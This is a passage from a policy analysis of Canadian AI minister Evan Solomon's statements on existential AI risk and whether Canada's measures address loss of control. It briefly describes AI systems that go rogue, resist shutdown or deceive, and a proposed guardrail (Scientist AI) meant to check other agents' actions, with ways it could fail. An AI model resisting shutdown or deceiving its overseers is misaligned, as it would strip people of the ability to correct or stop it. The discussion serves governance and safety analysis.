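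Solomon argued that Canada was starting from a position of strength in the same University Club of Toronto talk where he said that regulation creates value. Hinton's presence in the country was one of those strengths, according to Toronto Life. The magazine's publisher, Jason Maghanoy, moderated the event. He mentioned Hinton's existential warnings but moved straight on to youth jobs, and Solomon interrupted him there. The published account includes no reply from Solomon about Hinton's warnings.

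This is weak evidence that he was avoiding the subject. Maghanoy had raised two issues together without asking directly about extinction, and the article is a short report of a long conversation. It does show how easily the subject can go unanswered when an interviewer raises it alongside a more immediate one. Solomon was firmer about who should be in charge. Asked whether he trusted Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic to shape Canada's future, he said the real issue was whether he wanted "those guys to make the rules for us". He answered "absolutely not", because nobody had elected them.

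### September 2026

That autumn, some of the warnings came from inside AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%.

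Reporters asked Solomon about it the next day in Edmonton, where he was announcing $13 million for AI literacy courses. According to CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, he said the government was following the situation closely, such warnings weren't new, and there were regulatory and technical solutions to the dangers. He named the privacy legislation, the new regulator, investment in AI safety, Bengio's research and work with other countries. He also said there were "real concerns" about AI's negative consequences.

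This was his most confident statement on the subject, and it's hard to reconcile with what Hinton had told senators in February: "We don't know the solution to the existential threat." Bengio's work may eventually produce a technical solution, but it is still research. Coxon had complained that two companies were racing to build something that could kill people, but Solomon's regulatory examples were about data and corporate accountability. Solomon didn't say whether he believed Coxon, or which of his solutions would slow such a race.

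The following weekend Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. On 16 September, at a conference in Montreal, Solomon said the growing appetite for regulation was a "good thing". Someone then asked him whether he believed AI poses an existential risk.

"We take all the risks seriously," he replied. He added that he had called the warnings old to point out that the government had "already taken a lot of action", not to discount them. He cited the safety institute's funding, and the same day he announced a joint investment with Germany in Bengio's non-profit, LawZero.

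The Canadian Press noted that Solomon didn't directly answer the question about his own belief. His reply is consistent with thinking extinction is likely or thinking it is absurd. Solomon hasn't given a reason for leaving the question open, but there is an obvious political one. If he said yes, people would ask why Canada has no law against building such systems, and if he said no, he would be contradicting Hinton and Bengio, whose names he uses to promote Canadian AI.

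Before Solomon took office, François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, also wouldn't say whether AI threatens humanity. In CTV News' *Does AI pose a risk to humanity?*, he says he will "let the experts debate" what AI could do, and that his job is to move "from fear to opportunity". Solomon's answer was less dismissive, because he said the government was acting on the risk, and he put money into research on it the same day.

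He was vaguer about the calls for a slowdown. Gomez, on the same panel, objected to Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety, and called it a red flag for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. In the press report, Solomon neither agrees with Gomez nor argues that governments should set the pace, though the distrust of Altman and Amodei he had expressed at the University Club could have led him to either position. When asked whether Canada would lead on a global stability body, he said that Carney had discussed it with other leaders and that no country was trying to take credit. A week later, in The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026), he said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" and that he had met his international counterparts.

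### November 2026 and the alignment problem

Solomon's clearest description of the danger came at a press conference in Vancouver on 10 November. Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, recounts asking him whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. Solomon first discussed AI that Canada already regulates, such as medical devices, which need approval before sale. He then said Jäger was describing "a real concern" at the frontier, "what's called the ‘alignment problem’", in which people expect a system to do one thing and "it goes rogue and does something else".

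Jäger hadn't used the term, at least in his published account, so Solomon seems to have raised it himself. Solomon's definition is roughly right, but it doesn't fit his 2025 comparison of AI to an electric saw, since a saw can't go rogue. By November 2026 he was publicly describing a system that acts against its makers' intentions, which is where Hinton's argument starts.

He divided the government's response into domestic and international parts, and began the domestic part with the familiar subjects of children, privacy and data. He said his bill would let people have their data deleted and deepfakes taken down, and would stop surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set what each customer pays. He then mentioned the safety institute, a partnership with Britain to track alignment problems, the Technology Stability Board and Bengio, who he said was "really worried about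 this very issue".

Jäger's published account has no direct answer to the question about slowing down. The question was also wrong to focus on adoption if the worry is loss of control, because Canadian companies could stop buying AI without changing what Anthropic or OpenAI builds. But Solomon did make a comment relevant to a pause: "To solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI." That is a fair description of Bengio's project, and it suggests that Solomon would rather develop safer systems than stop development. A company racing to build superintelligence might say the same thing, so much depends on who builds the better AI and whether they finish before someone else builds a dangerous one.

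His vocabulary had changed a lot since the summer of 2025, when he spoke of "safety" without explaining it. In February 2026 he told Thériault that there were "real questions and concerns" about general AI, and by November he had named the technical problem and said it was real. He had also stopped making the point about consensus, at least in his answers that autumn. But he still hadn't said whether he thought AI could cause human extinction, or whether he would support a pause if other countries agreed to one.

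## Whether the measures he cites address loss of control

Solomon was pairing regulatory solutions with technical ones well before Jacob Coxon resigned. In April 2026, he told the Senate of Canada that the country was working on both with trusted partners. By November, the measures he cited ranged from medical-device approval to the proposed Technology Stability Board. Most of these measures are useful, but a measure makes loss of control less likely only if it changes what developers do while they train a model or run it in-house, or helps people stop a system that has already gone wrong.

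### Laws that start with a product

Medical devices are Solomon's best example of AI that Canada already regulates. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada made the same argument more broadly in its June 2026 briefing note, which lists the existing privacy law, the Copyright Act, the Criminal Code and the Food and Drugs Act among the laws that apply to AI.

These laws apply when someone does a particular thing with AI, such as selling a device, collecting personal data or committing fraud, regardless of how capable the model is. If a company in California trained a system that resists being shut down and used it only to write the company's own code, Canada's rules on medical devices would not apply.

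Privacy law comes closest to affecting training, because developers need huge amounts of data, much of it about people. A strict regulator could make some training more expensive or unlawful. But Bill C-36 would widen the exceptions that let developers train on publicly accessible information without consent. Even a developer that removed every Canadian's personal details from its data could still build a dangerous system.

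Having to document their systems for one regulator could plausibly make companies better at spotting other dangers, but nobody has shown that this works for loss of control. The new regulator's powers are a better test. Solomon could fairly count C-36 as frontier regulation if it let the regulator halt a training run because of what the model might do, and not just because of whose data the company used, but the bill's rights and penalties concern personal data.

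The smaller measures have similar limits:

| Measure | Power over companies | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Bill C-36 | Binding once in force, with fines | Misuse of personal data |
| Bill C-34 | Binding once in force | Harm to users of chatbots and social media |
| Medical-device approval | Binding now, before sale | Unsafe medical products |
| Voluntary code of conduct | None | Risks from advanced generative AI |
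| Canada Trusted AI Certification | No obligation announced | Untrustworthy products on the market |
| Watermarking of AI content | No obligation announced | Deepfakes and other deception |

The voluntary code, launched in 2023, at least covers the relevant kind of model, since its signatories promise to reduce risks when they develop and manage advanced generative systems. Solomon told senators that IBM, Telus and Cohere had signed. He gave the number of signatories as 48, but his department put it at 46 in a note two months later. Solomon also acknowledged to senators that the code is non-binding, so companies can ignore it.

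The certification programme and watermarking come from *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Government of Canada published in June 2026. Its chapter on protecting Canadians discusses deepfakes, biased decisions and exposed data, but not loss of control. The closest it comes is a promise to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats. This is a sensible response to a model like Claude Mythos, but it depends on the companies' cooperation.

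### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

CAISI is much more relevant to loss of control, because the government created it to study the most advanced systems. The previous government set aside $50 million over five years in Budget 2024 and launched the institute that November. In its June 2026 strategy, the government promised another $50 million to track emerging risks, carry out technical research and evaluate models, bringing the total to $100 million. When Solomon mentioned $50 million to Luc Thériault in February 2026, he could only have meant the first sum. In September and November he was citing the second.

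Most of CAISI's research takes place outside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. According to the department's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), an office there handles policy and international work. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds academics, manages one group of projects, and the National Research Council runs another. CIFAR's share included ten smaller grants and two longer projects, one on synthetic content in the justice system and the other on AI's bias against dialects. The council's 13 projects ranged from deepfake detection to the risks of autonomous AI agents. The work on agents and the grants for making models follow human values bear directly on loss of control, but much of the rest concerns more familiar harms.

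CAISI also tests models with its counterparts abroad, and contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to evaluations led by Singapore and Britain. Such tests can show whether a model's safeguards work outside English, which matters in a country with as many languages as Canada, but they don't show whether a model would resist being switched off.

CAISI's work with Britain on alignment is more relevant. The Government of Canada (2025) announced that CAISI would give $1 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced systems predictable and responsive to human oversight. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board. The project had about $29 million in backing when Canada joined. It offers researchers computing power, access to private investors, and grants of up to $1.8 million, which is more than Canada's entire contribution. In Jäger's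 account, Solomon described the partnership as a way to track alignment issues, but the 2025 announcement is about funding research, not monitoring companies' models.

CAISI has also examined OpenAI, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Solomon said on 10 April 2026 that the institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). "We will get accountability," he said. CAISI doesn't appear to have published any findings from this review by early December.

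The review mainly covered how OpenAI identifies dangerous users and when it tells the police. That may have been useful, but a company could do both perfectly and still train a model it can't control. Seeing a company's procedures is also different from testing its strongest model before release, or while only its own staff can use it.

CAISI can't demand a model or block its release. The department describes its role as research, joint testing, guidance and partnerships with companies. Solomon said in November that the institute "looks at" model release, which is true only in that it can study the question.

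The power to stop a release lies with the developer. That September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it had failed to meet safety standards in the company's own tests, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). If CAISI had found the same problem and OpenAI had disagreed, the institute could have told Solomon, but no law allowed him to overrule the company. Cancelling a release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

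Testing could still reduce the danger by giving governments evidence that they would otherwise have to get from the companies. The government promised "transparent evaluations" of models in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). CAISI will have more influence than its legal position suggests if it starts publishing tests of frontier models for deception or resistance to shutdown and developers change their plans as a result.

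### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero is the only large item on Solomon's list designed specifically to keep AI systems from going rogue. Bengio wants to separate understanding the world from acting in it. Developers train most current models first to imitate human writing and then to complete tasks. LawZero (2025) describes Scientist AI as moving "beyond human imitation" to understand and explain data and produce trustworthy hypotheses. It would have no memory or goals and would act as a check on other models, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

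As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action, such as changing some code, is to cause harm. If the probability were too high, the surrounding software would block the action. A system with no goals would have no reason to adopt the dangerous sub-goals that worry Hinton, or to lie about another system's plans.

That answer is elegant, but it leaves hard problems. Scientist AI would have to predict the consequences of actions proposed by an agent that might be better at planning than it is. Someone could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out its answers. The guardrail also offers no protection if a developer chooses not to install it.

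LawZero is still building Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which would be essential to training and evaluating the system's "core components" at scale. The non-profit doesn't appear to have shown a complete version successfully policing a frontier agent. Solomon's statement to senators in April that LawZero "is an AI that is built to police AI systems" describes the non-profit's goal more accurately than its progress so far.

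Reports of the public funding differ, but most of the figures are consistent. LawZero (2026) said on 16 September that Canada and Germany had announced up to $300 million between them. A week later, Solomon told reporters that Canada was investing $150 million, according to The Canadian Press. That is half of the maximum, and Germany is presumably providing the other half. Jäger attributed $150 million to the two countries together, which doesn't match LawZero's figure.

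Earlier official documents don't show how the money is divided. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) described LawZero's work only as a potential area for cooperation. The June strategy praised LawZero and promised support for foundation models built with safety at their core, but gave no sum for either. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership. If Canada pays its full share, it will have committed more to LawZero than to CAISI.

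Bengio doesn't think this project could stand in for binding rules. He spoke at the same Montreal conference as Solomon in October 2025, days after signing an open letter that urged a ban on developing superintelligence. "We don't just need regulation, we need international treaties," he said, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*. It's odd for a minister to present Bengio's research as part of the solution without addressing the treaties Bengio says are also necessary.

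Solomon does have a good argument for funding the research first. If nobody knows how to build safe superintelligence, a law requiring it achieves little unless it works as a ban. A working guardrail would give regulators something concrete to require. But companies keep training stronger models while the research continues, and it might not finish in time.

It would help if independent testers had a highly capable agent try to get harmful actions past Scientist AI and published how often it succeeded. If Scientist AI did well, the next question would be whether leading companies installed it even when it slowed their products down or cost them money. Voluntary adoption would reduce the need for a law requiring it, but if companies didn't install it, a law would be needed however well it worked.

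### The Technology Stability Board and the Paris Call

Carney's model for international cooperation comes from finance. G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for dangers in the financial system, agree on standards and review one another's progress. The board can't force a country to do anything. Its standards take effect when national authorities adopt them, and banks comply because those authorities can punish them.

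The Financial Stability Board is difficult to copy for AI because its member countries already had bank regulators to put its standards into effect, whereas Canada has no frontier AI regulator to do the same for a new board. Shared tests and prompt warnings about incidents could still help governments notice a loss of control early, but stopping one would require national powers that Solomon hasn't proposed.

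The idea was partly about access to models from the start, as well as safety. At a G7 lunch in June 2026, executives and leaders discussed a forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models. Sam Altman had suggested it, and Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI hoped that such standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. The week before the lunch, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, citing security. A forum designed to guarantee access could be reluctant to impose restrictions.

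Carney publicly called for a technology stability board in September. On 22 September, Solomon said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international AI safety organization (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). When reporters asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including the proposed chatbot rules.

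By November the board was still a proposal. Solomon told Jäger that it would let countries work together on testing, evaluation, incident reporting and model release. No founding members, budget or start date seem to have followed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had said in September that she wanted to work with Canada and others on evaluation, verification and early warning, so a coalition is possible. But the companies Coxon had criticized are American, and Donald Trump was calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

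Canada was one of six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

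Solomon doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the Paris Call. The next day in Vancouver, he was asked about safeguards, and Jäger's account of his answer includes the Technology Stability Board but not the agreement Canada had just joined. That's surprising, since the Call was more concrete than the board and directly about his portfolio. He may have forgotten to mention it, or he may have seen it as Carney's responsibility.

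Canada already belongs to other international efforts, most of them voluntary. One is the G7's code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, which includes a questionnaire about how they manage risks. Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) point out in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* that a company gets recognition for completing the questionnaire even if its answers are wrong or its practices are poor. Canada has also signed a legally binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, but had not ratified it as of June 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *International Engagement on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

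Progress on the board would be clear if its members agreed on what makes a model too dangerous to train or release, and if at least one country with a leading AI company gave its regulator the power to enforce that agreement.

### How much Canada could do alone

Solomon's case for moving with allies is stronger than his critics sometimes allow. He wants to avoid rules that would "choke off" Canadian innovators, and told senators that Europeans worried their own safety rules had constrained innovation too much. Canada is also exposed to American pressure. Carney dropped a tax on large technology companies to keep trade talks with the United States from stalling, and the loss of Mythos and Fable showed that Washington can also cut off access to AI models.

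At the Montreal conference, Michael McGrath, the European commissioner for justice and consumer protection, disagreed with Solomon's general approach, arguing that rules make innovation possible and that "accountability comes alive through rules". Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, called strong enforcement "low-hanging fruit". Neither was talking mainly about superintelligence, and Dufresne's comment was about privacy. Bengio and the ethics committee witnesses are the ones who want Canada to restrict frontier development itself.

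Canada could do more about the safety of AI developed on its own soil. The government asked companies to propose AI data centres of more than 100 megawatts and received over 160 proposals. Its note lists seven criteria for judging them, including energy, Indigenous participation and Canadian sovereignty, but none covers the safety of the models trained there. Canada could, without Washington's permission, refuse to support a data centre unless its users agreed to independent testing. It could also make safety reports a condition of government contracts and funding, as da Mota and colleagues proposed for G7 members.

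These steps would have drawbacks. A developer could build elsewhere, and the first company affected by any rule on Canadian training would probably be Cohere, which the government is trying to turn into a national champion. The steps also wouldn't affect a model that OpenAI trains in Texas. But Canada can avoid adding to the danger even if it can't remove it, and a Canadian rule might give its allies an example to follow.

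Europe is the best place to look for evidence on whether Solomon or Hinton is right, because it has a binding AI law and a much larger market than Canada's. If the leading companies kept their best models out of Europe because of its safety rules, Solomon's fear of driving firms away would look justified. If they complied and then offered the same test results to everyone else, that would support Hinton's view that companies would rather meet a strict country's rules than build a separate product for it.

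### Geist's charge that the strategy puts off hard choices

Geist (2026) criticised the national strategy on 4 June, the day it came out. He thought spending money was the easy part and that the government had put off many of the hard policy decisions. It had no plans for AI-specific regulation and was relying instead on new privacy rules and another attempt at online safety law. Geist saw little change in Solomon, who had begun his time as minister by complaining about too much emphasis on regulation.

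Geist wants legal frameworks that encourage investment and trust, and he warned in the same post that bad legislation carries real risks. He isn't asking for a law against superintelligence. His complaint is more damaging in one way because Solomon can't dismiss him as a doomer or as someone who wants to stop AI. Geist also argued that Ottawa will never outspend the market, so its main contribution has to be good law. The same is true of safety, where $100 million for CAISI is useful but can't match what the largest companies spend on making their models more capable.

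Solomon told senators in April that "we have to get good information to make good law", which is a partial defence. Canada has already seen one AI bill fail, and it would be reasonable to learn how OpenAI works before writing another. But the defence depends on the government getting that information and acting on it. Nearly eight months later, CAISI had published no assessment and there was no sign of a bill on frontier models.
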